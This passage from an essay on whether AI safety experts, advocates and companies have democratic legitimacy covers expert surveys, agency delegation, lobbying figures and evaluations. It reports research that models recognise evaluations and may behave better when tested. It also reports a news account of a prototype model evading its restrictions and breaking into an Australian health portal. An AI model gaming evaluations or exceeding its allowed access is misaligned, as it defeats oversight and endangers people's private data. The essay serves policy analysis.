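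Anna and Tom also had the advantage of an agreed number. Toby Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

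Suppose an expert's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk rests on an argument that has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the yearly risk would be 1 in 50 if it did. The total risk is then 0.00095 + 0.001, or about 1 in 500, and more than half of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. But the 5 per cent and the 1 in 50 are much less certain than the original estimate, and the expert who made the argument may not be the best person to supply them.

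### Which experts?

Politicians who want to defer to AI experts first have to decide who the experts are. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, while LeCun has dismissed such fears. A senator who consults one of the three could therefore hear either view, depending on which one he chooses.

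Surveys show a similar spread across the field. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

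The answers were also unstable. Other respondents, who were asked about the same outcome brought about specifically by humans losing control of AI, gave a higher median of 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. This inconsistency suggests that many researchers were guessing. The survey dates from late 2023, and some respondents have surely changed their minds as AI has improved.

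Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. More than three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Someone in the AI safety community could conclude that the sceptics haven't studied the problem, and a sceptic could reply that people read about a danger because they already believe in it. The survey cannot show which of them is right, so a politician who chooses between an expert on AI and an expert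 on AI catastrophe has to take a side in an unsettled dispute.

In other fields, people can eventually see whose predictions came true, but nobody can wait for human extinction to see who was right. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that many of the simple environments in which researchers study AI systems cannot represent extinction as an outcome, and that models rich enough to represent it may be too complex to analyse rigorously. Existing scientific methods might therefore be unable to detect the danger, though the paper takes no position on whether it is real. If its analysis is right, confidence that the danger is or isn't real depends partly on judgement that outsiders cannot check.

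Experts who disagree about a probability may still support the same policy, so their disagreement doesn't make every decision arbitrary. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) objects that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and at 0.1 per cent could both want companies to report serious incidents, since reporting is a small burden. They would probably disagree about a ban on new models. So a politician needs less agreement among experts for a mild law than for a severe one.

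In *What Is the Problem with Experts?* (2001), the sociologist and philosopher Stephen Turner distinguished experts by who accepts their claims and who pays them. Nearly everybody accepts the authority of physicists, partly because people who know no physics can see that it works. A massage therapist has authority only with the clients she has satisfied. Turner put experts in a separate group if foundations or other interested parties pay them to address the public before the public has accepted them as experts. AI safety researchers don't fit neatly into one group. When Hinton explains how neural networks learn, he has something like a physicist's authority. A foundation-funded institute that forecasts human extinction is closer to Turner's subsidised experts. That is no evidence that its forecast is wrong, but the institute cannot rely on the trust that people give to physics.

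In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, examined the scientific committees that advise American regulators on matters such as pesticides and drugs. Officially the committees dealt with science and the agencies with policy, but in practice they negotiated over where science ended, and the advice carried most weight when they could agree on that boundary. Her work suggests that people have to draw Christiano's line between ends and means case by case, and that whoever draws it gains power. *Technologies of Humility* (2003) argues that governments should also examine how experts frame a problem and who stands to gain or lose.

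*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three accounts of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, describes a process that could escape human control and end in catastrophe. The investor Marc Andreessen describes technology as the source of growth and human flourishing. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, treats technology as political and dependent on its context. A legislature that consulted only one of them would learn about very different problems, and would probably write a different law, depending on which it chose.

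### A critique from inside the field

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made many of these objections to their own field, the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that the field's most influential approach, which they called techno-utopian, depended on values that few people share. This approach combines the hope that technology will produce beings who live better lives than humans can, the view that more happy lives make the world better, and the belief that effects on the distant future can matter most of all.

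Cremer and Kemp's best example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". They note that under this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would probably find this strange. If a researcher uses this definition to estimate the probability of "existential catastrophe", her estimate depends partly on her view of what makes a future worth having, and readers who take it for a probability of extinction have misunderstood it. Cremer and Kemp say that journalists repeatedly made this mistake with Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century.

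Cremer and Kemp have less evidence for their claim that the public rejects these values. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judges acts by their results, and a survey of transhumanists in which 90 per cent of respondents were men. Neither survey measures what ordinary people think, and Cremer and Kemp call for more research on that. They accept that an unrepresentative view can be correct, but argue that relying on a single unusual view is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

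Part of the critique is out of date. Cremer and Kemp complained that Ord's book *The Precipice* treated AI as the greatest risk of the century but recommended research on making it safe instead of delaying or stopping it. Since then, the Future of Life Institute has called for a pause, and others in the community have supported similar measures. The laws that people in the community helped to write also depend less on visions of the far future than Bostrom's definition does. A person can worry about an incident that kills 50 Californians without having any opinion about humanity's future in space. But the more general objection still applies, because people who weigh risks and benefits differently, like Anna and Tom, will also disagree about a pause.

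As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions and, where possible, to study the probability of extinction separately from the question of what makes a future good. They also want citizens' assemblies to examine the field's policy proposals and the wider public to approve them. They give three reasons for involving the public: the future of humanity belongs to everyone, diverse groups make better judgements than uniform ones, and voters restrain extreme policies. The second reason is the weakest because, unlike the first, it relies partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that their theorem is close to trivial and cannot support such broad conclusions.

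The paper drew a large response, some of it before publication. Cremer wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that some senior scholars had tried to stop the paper because they feared it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. She said she didn't know whether the fear was justified. Several funders replied under the post that it was not, and some offered to pay for more criticism. Their replies are reassuring about those individuals. But scholars may censor themselves even if no funder would punish them, and if they do, their field will look more united to politicians than it is.

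Other replies addressed the argument. A commenter called Rubi thought the paper covered too much and often said a case existed without making it. Rubi also noted that it ignored how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. The authors answered that they had meant to identify unanswered questions, much as a research agenda does, and that critics were holding the paper to a higher standard than more orthodox work. Rubi's point about future generations is a good one, since people who don't yet exist cannot vote or sit in an assembly, but researchers have no mandate from them either.

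Some readers worried that an assembly of ordinary people would spend much less on preventing AI disasters and engineered pandemics. That would be a reason to avoid assemblies only if the experts' current priorities are right, which Cremer and Kemp dispute.

*How democratic is effective altruism really* quotes Cremer's later judgment that she had been "entirely unsuccessful in inspiring EAs to implement any of my suggestions". Some of those suggestions concerned who controls grants, and one response to them was titled *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, according to the podcast Critiques of EA (2023). This is a fair point about grants, because people may generally give their own money to causes they choose. But it doesn't carry over to legislation, because owning the money that pays for a draft law gives a donor no similar claim over the people who must obey it.

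### Is more participation the answer?

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) argues that the public need not take part in all of these decisions, even if experts have no special right to make them. He opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that such participation is often unnecessary for legitimacy, because many choices about software don't involve the kind of power that requires public authorisation. It also duplicates the work of existing institutions, and it takes time and money, which can itself produce injustice. Participants may overlook moral problems that don't affect them. And where an AI system treats people unjustly, including more of them in decisions may do nothing to correct the injustice.

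These are serious objections to involving the public everywhere. A parent with two jobs will attend fewer consultations than a retired engineer or a paid lobbyist, so more meetings could make influence less equal. But the objections have less force against Cremer and Kemp, who want the public to judge which large risks to accept. That choice plainly involves power over others. Ter-Minassian adds that many decisions about AI are less technical than people assume, because they concern effects on work or privacy that anyone can understand. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Annette Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, although they accept that it may have real drawbacks.

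Himmelreich doesn't want to leave AI policy to experts either. He would make the institutions that carry out collective decisions more democratic. For example, an agency that sets the threshold at which a model fails a safety test could publish the value judgement behind that threshold and defend it before elected legislators with the power to change the threshold. This would require much less of ordinary citizens than an assembly would, but legislators or their staff would need to understand the test well enough to argue about it.

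## Can good results make expert-made AI policy legitimate?

An agency that published its value judgements and defended them before legislators would still need a reason to have power. Its supporters would probably answer that it keeps people safe. This appeals to output legitimacy, and Scharpf's argument applies fairly easily to AI. People cannot protect themselves individually from a dangerous AI system, and the market won't protect them, because a company that releases one bears only part of the harm. If experts can reduce the danger and politicians working alone cannot, a government that gives the experts some power will serve its people better than one that doesn't. Most democracies already do this with monetary policy, by letting an unelected committee at the central bank set interest rates.

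### Why politicians give power away

Expertise alone may not be enough reason to give a central bank the power to make policy decisions. The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone defended independent agencies, but in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998) he argued that expertise alone couldn't explain them, since politicians write very detailed tax laws and parliaments can hire consultants. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, wants such agencies to have less power, but he agrees with Majone on this point. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he wrote that expert bodies could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians.

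Both men think the better reason is that politicians find it hard to keep promises. Majone's examples include public utilities. A water company spends heavily on pipes that it cannot move or use for anything else. Once the pipes are laid, politicians can win votes by forcing the price of water below the cost of supplying it. The company expects this, so it builds too little. If an independent regulator sets the price, the company has more reason to invest. Central banks solve a similar problem, because a government may promise low inflation and then want a boom before the next election.

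Majone thought agencies should give public reasons for their decisions, and that politicians should be able to overrule them, but only openly and with some political consequences. In Germany, the economics minister can permit a merger that the Cartel Office has forbidden, but must first obtain the opinion of another independent body. Ministers rarely permit such mergers. If politicians could overrule an agency without consequences, nobody could rely on its promises, but if overruling it were nearly impossible, the agency would lose legitimacy.

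Majone also argued that European regulation mostly made people better off without taking much from anyone, so it had little need for electoral approval. Scharpf replied that opening monopoly services to competition may have helped consumers but also destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs. Schäfer (2006) objected that in many fields of European policy people disagree about the goals themselves. Majone accepted that only elected politicians should settle serious conflicts of values, which means much of this dispute is about how often such conflicts arise. In AI policy they arise often, as Anna and Tom's disagreement over the medicines showed.

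### Tucker's conditions applied to AI

Politicians find it hard to keep promises in almost every field, so this argument could justify handing most of government to independent agencies. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, therefore set seven conditions that a legislature should meet before it insulates an agency from everyday politics. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them.

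The legislature has to specify a goal, after wide public debate. "Prevent AI catastrophes" leaves open how much safety is enough. Tucker complains that American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety", and a law requiring an agency to make frontier AI "safe" would have the same fault. California's SB 53 is better in one respect, because it defines a catastrophe by deaths and damage, but it doesn't set an acceptable chance of one.

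Society's preferences also have to be fairly settled. As Tucker points out, nobody seriously calls for high inflation or more financial crises, whereas opinion on environmental policy is badly divided. AI seems to fall in between. Nobody wants a million deaths, but people disagree about how many medicines or years of progress are worth giving up to make those deaths less likely.

The third condition, that politicians have trouble committing themselves, is plainly met here. A safety rule imposes costs now to prevent harm later, perhaps under a different government. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six ways of governing AI, notes that an executive order of January 2025 revoked the previous administration's federal safety requirements. But President Trump had campaigned on doing this and won the election. Tucker would use independent agencies to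 protect a policy that most people already support. Protecting one side's policy from the other side's voters would be a misuse of his argument.

The agency's instruments have to work, and experts outside the agency have to be able to check them. Central bankers have a reasonable idea of what higher interest rates do to inflation, but nobody can say with similar confidence how much a safety test reduces the chance of a catastrophe. AI has plenty of outside experts, though some depend on the same few funders.

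The agency must not make big choices about who gains and loses, or about society's values. According to *Unelected Power* (2018), The American Interest's review of Tucker's book, a legislature that gives an agency conflicting goals only moves the hard choice elsewhere. An agency that could ban a model would be choosing between patients who need new medicines and people who might die in a disaster. If it issued licences, it would also affect which companies could compete. An agency that only tested models and published the results would make much smaller choices.

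Finally, legislators must be able to oversee the agency, and society must be able to give its officials enough esteem that they want a reputation for doing the job well. Congress would struggle to oversee the agency because it abolished its own technology office in the 1990s. Esteem would be harder to earn than it is for a central banker, whose reputation depends partly on a public inflation figure, because the head of an AI safety agency would have no comparable measure.

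Few real agencies meet every condition. Money and Banking finds several ways the US Federal Reserve doesn't match them, but still considers the case for its independence compelling. AI safety, however, falls short on the conditions that matter most for legitimacy, which are a clear goal and the absence of big choices about values. A legislature could defend having an agency test models against a standard set in law, but it would have much more trouble defending an agency that decided for itself how safe AI should be.

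### Ten quiet years

The missing figure is a serious problem for any argument from results. Suppose that there is a 1 per cent chance of an AI disaster each year, and that a rule drafted by experts cuts it to 0.5 per cent. If the risk stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the chances of ten years without a disaster are:

- with the rule: 0.995^10, or about 95.1 per cent
- without the rule: 0.99^10, or about 90.4 per cent

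If the disaster would kill a million people, the rule prevents about 47,000 expected deaths over the decade. But a decade without a disaster is only about 1.05 times as likely with the rule as without it (0.951 divided by 0.904). Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the rule halved the risk or did nothing should, after such a decade, be about 51 per cent confident that it worked. It would take roughly 218 years without a disaster for the evidence to favour the rule by three to one.

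A disaster would be only slightly better evidence. The chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 5 per cent with the rule and 10 per cent without it, so a disaster is only about twice as likely if the rule does nothing. The public would probably conclude that the agency had failed, even though it might have been doing its job well.

A rule's results are easier to judge when the danger is greater. If a rule cut the yearly risk of a disaster from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, ten years without one would be about 3.2 times as likely with the rule as without it, but few people would accept risks that high in order to test a rule. AI systems also change quickly, so the risk won't stay constant, and a good record with one generation of models is weak evidence about the next. A decade without a disaster therefore wouldn't prove that the rule worked, as the people who wrote it might claim,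 or that the danger was imaginary, as their opponents might.

Authority that rests only on good results is also lost when results are bad. Writing about the euro crisis in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity and Its Collapse*, Scharpf connected monetary union with a "failure of output legitimacy". Tucker makes the related point that voters can throw out a failed government and still believe in the system, but they cannot vote out a regulator. An AI agency would need to give people some other reason to obey it in the year after a disaster, when it might have the most to do.

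### Evidence short of a disaster

Bank regulators have a milder version of the same problem, because banking crises are rare. They also keep much of what they know about individual banks confidential, so legislators may learn that supervision was poor only after a bank collapses. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime. He would rather have politicians decide how severe a shock the banking system should be able to survive, and have regulators check whether it could.

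A legislature could try something similar with AI by requiring, for example, that a model's safeguards withstand skilled attackers for a set number of hours. An agency could then publish which models had passed, and legislators could question the agency about those results as well as about whether a catastrophe had occurred.

The evidence would come from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Their main weakness, Rost explains, is that they can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. For example, a tester who fails to get a model to help design a weapon may simply have asked in the wrong way. Rost also cites research in which models recognised evaluations with up to 80 per cent accuracy, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would elsewhere.

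Incident reports cover what happens outside the laboratory. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of harm from medical devices, including more than 1,250 that use AI, and can recall faulty devices. Rost rates its accountability as strong. A faulty device usually harms a few patients at a time, so the harms can be counted. But a rise in reports about frontier AI could mean that the systems had become more dangerous, that more people were using them or that companies were reporting incidents more honestly.

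Near misses are probably the best substitute for disasters as evidence of whether a rule works. American nuclear regulators study serious malfunctions at reactors and estimate how close each one came to damaging the core. Suppose that AI near misses are 100 times as common as disasters, that they happen independently and that the rule halves both. People should then expect ten near misses per decade without the rule and five with it. Exactly five near misses in a decade would be about 4.6 times as likely with the rule as without it, so that result would be far better evidence for the rule than a decade without a disaster.

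Judging a rule by counting near misses only works if near misses have the same causes as disasters and if companies report them equally often with and without the rule. Neither is certain. A company that expects a report to lead to a ban has a good reason to describe a near miss as something else.

### Who can overrule the expert bodies?

Some of the best-known expert bodies in AI have very little power that good results would need to justify. A minister created Britain's AI Security Institute without legislation. According to Rost, the institute cannot compel a company to disclose information, require changes to a model or block its release. It tests models that companies choose to share, and if a company refuses, nobody has to tell Parliament. Ministers can redirect the institute as they please, and its mandate changed twice in its first 15 months. Its scope excludes bias and discrimination.

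Rost gives the institute the lowest grade for its ability to correct or halt AI systems, though these ratings are one author's judgements. The criticism is that the institute has too little authority. This makes the worry about unelected experts less pressing, because a body that cannot force anyone to comply needs little authorisation. Parliament could change this by making evaluations compulsory, but it had not done so by early 2026, and the government's AI update that September listed no frontier AI bill.

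The EU's AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission and is backed by its legal powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Companies can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts. The European Parliament cannot reverse an individual decision, though it can dismiss the whole Commission.

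The Commission may also change the amount of computing power above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The researcher in the imagined case in effect set such a figure alone, but in the EU either the Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, can block a change. This is close to the open override that Majone wanted, provided members of the Parliament have staff who understand what the figure means.

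The Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office. The panel can issue a formal alert about a dangerous model, but the Commission decides whether to act. The International AI Safety Report has no legal force and makes no policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio chairs the group of experts who write it, and about 30 governments have nominated people to advise them. These experts still help set the agenda by choosing which risks to cover, but that kind of influence needs open competition more than a mandate.

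### "Technocratic drift" in the European Union

In *Regulating AI without the people*, Ahmed Alrawi (2025) accuses the EU of "technocratic drift". He says that ordinary citizens and non-profit groups could hardly take part in the consultations on the AI Act, while industry groups such as DigitalEurope shaped the Act's language. He begins with a Dutch scandal in which the tax authorities, using an algorithm, wrongly accused parents of benefits fraud and disproportionately targeted families with dual nationality. They ordered a single mother to repay €30,000. Before governments adopt national AI plans, Alrawi wants them to hold local forums and make a particular effort to reach poor, migrant and rural people. He also wants an independent observatory to study how AI affects people in different regions.

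The Dutch case is a good reason to listen to people whom AI systems have harmed, because they may know things that experts miss. It is not evidence about how the EU wrote the AI Act. Alrawi also treats industry lobbying and expert influence as one problem. The influence of an industry lobby like DigitalEurope would be a problem even if technical experts had no influence.

The obvious reply is that elected bodies passed the Act. The European Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and ministers from the member states then adopted it. Rost calls it the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world. Elected bodies have also changed it since, using a later law, the Digital Omnibus, to postpone some of its main obligations. The Act has therefore proved easier to change than Scharpf (2009) would suggest. In *Legitimacy in the multilevel European polity*, he warned that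 European law is almost irreversible once adopted, because any change needs a proposal from the Commission and very broad agreement. In this case, however, the Commission wanted the change.

The reply is weaker on the details. Tucker denies that a legally valid vote by an elected assembly makes delegation legitimate by itself, since the assembly may have left the important choices to somebody else. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies to fill in the requirements for high-risk systems, and Unver reports that several standards were still unfinished in 2026. Voters cannot remove the people who write the standards if they do the job badly. Rost mentions similar complaints about the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, where industry allegedly had better access than civil society. Alrawi's charge is therefore much more convincing about the standards than about the Act.

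### Delegated authority and informal influence

Scharpf wrote in 2009 that institutions exempt from elections still operate "in the shadow of democratic majorities". This is why results can count in favour of a central bank. Legislators gave it a goal, they can compare inflation with that goal, and in most countries they can change the law if they are unhappy. Good results are a reason to keep the arrangement, but they can't have been the reason to start it, because legislators then had only a forecast and their own authority to act on it. *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (Tucker, 2020) called purely economic justifications "not remotely sufficient", even for central banks.

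An AI agency could earn continued support in the same way, but more slowly and with worse evidence. If a legislature had set the agency's goal and could revoke its powers, a good record on evaluations and near misses would be a reason to let it keep them, though ten years without a disaster would add very little to that case.

Good results do much less to legitimize informal influence. Suppose the researcher in the imagined case slips a clause into the senator's bill the night before the vote, and the clause later prevents a disaster. People would be glad of the clause, but few would say she had been entitled to add it. A rival expert could have promised good results from the opposite clause, and nobody could have known in advance which of them was right.

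Her success would give the senator a good reason to ask for her advice again, but he would still have to be free to refuse it. Independent officials work under tighter limits. Tucker expects them to keep to the task legislators gave them and stay out of wider political arguments. Advocates don't have to accept these limits, since they hold no office. But they can't also claim the authority of a central banker, who has a narrow job that the legislature can take away.

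## Does it matter that AI companies have no mandate either?

When critics say that AI safety advocates have no mandate, the advocates commonly reply that the companies have none either. If the researcher in the imagined case had stayed out of the senator's office, they argue, a few unelected chief executives would have decided how much danger frontier AI is allowed to pose. Guardrails, a political group that campaigns for AI regulation, made a similar argument in Common Dreams in the summer of 2026, telling Democrats that they could either fight or stay quiet while "a handful of billionaires write the rules".

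Sometimes the reply that AI companies have no mandate either is only a tu quoque (Latin for "you too"), which answers an accusation by turning it on someone else. It can expose a double standard, as when a company with dozens of lobbyists complains about an institute with one. But it doesn't justify the institute's influence, because one group's lack of a mandate doesn't give another group a mandate.

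Advocates can defend their influence better by arguing that it limits the companies' influence than by pointing out that the companies have no mandate either. They can make two claims of this sort. The first is that AI policy would be even less representative of the public if only the companies took part. The second is that advocates are a countervailing power, meaning an organised interest strong enough to check another. Either claim could justify some influence, but only if certain things are true of the companies, the public and the advocates.

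### Customers' consent

Companies can object that they never needed a mandate. A bakery can sell bread without one, though it needs customers, who can go elsewhere, and must obey laws made by elected legislators. Steven Boykey Sidley, a Daily Maverick columnist who wants the public to have a say over AI, describes this traditional view fairly: companies build products, citizens decide whether they are worth the price, and governments occasionally ban poisons or unsafe work. Advocates might even need more authorisation than companies, because a company that releases a model is only making an offer, while an advocate of a testing law wants the state to force somebody to do something.

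This is a good defence of much of what AI companies do. If someone pays for a chatbot that writes dull poems, that is between her and the company. But it fails when a product endangers people who never bought it. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model evaded its restrictions during training and broke into part of an Australian government health statistics portal that held private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that staff check once a day. Australians who rely on the portal faced this risk whether or not they were OpenAI customers.

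Imposing a risk on bystanders isn't always wrong. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and nobody could drive if every pedestrian had to consent. Most people accept this because elected governments set speed limits and require insurance, and because nearly everyone at risk also benefits from roads. The danger to bystanders therefore means that an AI company and its customers can't settle the acceptable level of risk between themselves, though it doesn't rule out every release of a risky model.

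Insurance and lawsuits would not solve the problem if the danger is a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion causes a disaster that kills a million people. If courts valued each life at $10 million, somewhat less than American agencies do when they weigh costs and benefits, the damages would be $10 trillion. The company could pay at most a tenth of that before it went bankrupt, so its owners would have a financial reason to consider only about a tenth of the harm.

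Sidley quotes Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, as saying that about six people are determining the future of eight billion without their consent. Harris also claimed that the heads of the leading AI companies believe there is a 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity, but he gave no source. The objection about consent would hold even if the odds were lower. But Sidley admits that he has no idea what a referendum on AI would ask, which suggests that universal consent isn't a practical alternative.

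### Private government

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Private Government* (2017) that states are not the only governments. In her account, government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with penalties. It is private when the people under it have no say in how it is run and cannot hold it to account. She applied this to employers, who may control what their workers wear, when they can use the toilet and sometimes what they post online at home. She rejected the usual reply that workers can quit, comparing it to denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in the same book that she underrated how far competition for workers restrains employers.

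Anderson's theory applies most directly to people who work for AI companies. An engineer who thinks a release is unsafe can object or resign, but she has no vote on it. The theory applies less neatly to the public. OpenAI gives no orders to a pedestrian in Sydney, and exposing her to danger is different from governing her. But the pedestrian cannot quit, and people normally expect a government to decide how much danger strangers should bear. Anderson also pointed out that calling something private suggests it is nobody else's business, and a decision that could kill people outside the company is clearly their business.

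Some executives accept that nobody authorised them to make decisions about AI. When an interviewer on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, which was one reason he favoured regulation. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained that if he were an outsider, he would want to know why OpenAI's leaders got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never set up such a board.

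Altman later stressed a different safeguard, saying in 2023 that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him that November, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within a week he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The public has no legal power to dismiss an AI company's chief executive, and OpenAI's board, which had that power, could not make the dismissal last.

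### Authority that nobody delegated

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the political theorists Erman and Furendal argue that a company cannot make up for its lack of a mandate by behaving democratically. What they call "democratic agents" decide on policies and laws on behalf of people who have authorised them, through an election or through delegation by an elected body. "Agents of democracy" merely strengthen values such as transparency, inclusion and accountability. A company that published all its safety tests could be an agent of democracy, provided it wasn't just trying to win customers' trust. But it would not be a democratic agent, even if it faithfully passed on what citizens wanted, because its authority would not have come from them.

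Erman and Furendal describe three sources of influence. Epistemic authority comes from a reputation for judging what is known, market authority from economic weight, and moral authority from pursuing aims that people generally think good. AI companies have epistemic and market authority. An advocate such as a safety institute may have epistemic and moral authority but, like the companies, is unelected.

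They do think that groups with moral authority are more likely to get a mandate. Under the Geneva Conventions, for example, states gave the International Committee of the Red Cross the task of monitoring compliance with humanitarian law. States have rarely given companies this kind of authority. But hardly anybody objects to protecting wounded soldiers, while people still disagree about how much priority to give AI catastrophes. The advocates have a better chance of a mandate than the companies, but they won't have one until a government delegates something to them.

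### How much do the companies lobby?

The comparative claim assumes that companies would dominate AI policy if advocates stayed away. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI issues in 2025. That was 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022. Because many lobbyists have several clients, the report also counted lobbyist-client pairings. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82 per cent. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

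These figures overstate how many people lobby for AI developers. Tanglis and O'Grady included anyone whose filings mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles even once, and many of the corporate clients were retailers, film companies or hospitals. A hospital association may well want different laws from Nvidia. Even so, the AI safety community makes up only part of the remaining 18 per cent, which also includes unions, universities and every other kind of advocacy group.

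According to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), 11 large technology companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10 per cent more than a year earlier. Six of those companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, or about two for every three members of Congress. Companies that specialise in AI started with small lobbying budgets. Anthropic's quarterly spending rose from $360,000 in early 2025 to $1.56 million a year later (Fortune, 2026).

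Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put their combined spending at about $7.5 million, but the filings add up to $5.79 million, a gap that Infobae attributes to the companies' different accounting methods. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, slightly more than the three filings combined.

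As with Horizon's fellows, this is evidence of access. A company's spending doesn't show that it changed a decision, and a topic listed in a filing doesn't show which side the company took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) pointed out. Tanglis and O'Grady say the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI, but Congress passes few laws on most subjects, whether or not lobbyists are involved.

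Lobbying figures also leave out grants, the AI safety community's main way of spending money. Open Philanthropy's $97 million for the Georgetown think tank is close to the $105 million or more that 11 Big Tech companies spent on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Sludge (2026). The comparison is rough, because the grants covered several years and paid for research on many subjects, and companies fund research too. Still, lobbying filings alone make the advocates look more outmatched than they are. Neither figure includes spending on elections.

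### The White House Accord and SAFA

Lobbyists still have to persuade an official to act, but two developments in September 2026 would leave more decisions to the companies themselves. On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), they also agreed to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and no legislature voted on it.

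Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. SAFA would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for incident reports, decide how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and accredit auditors, according to a Chinese account of that story, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026).

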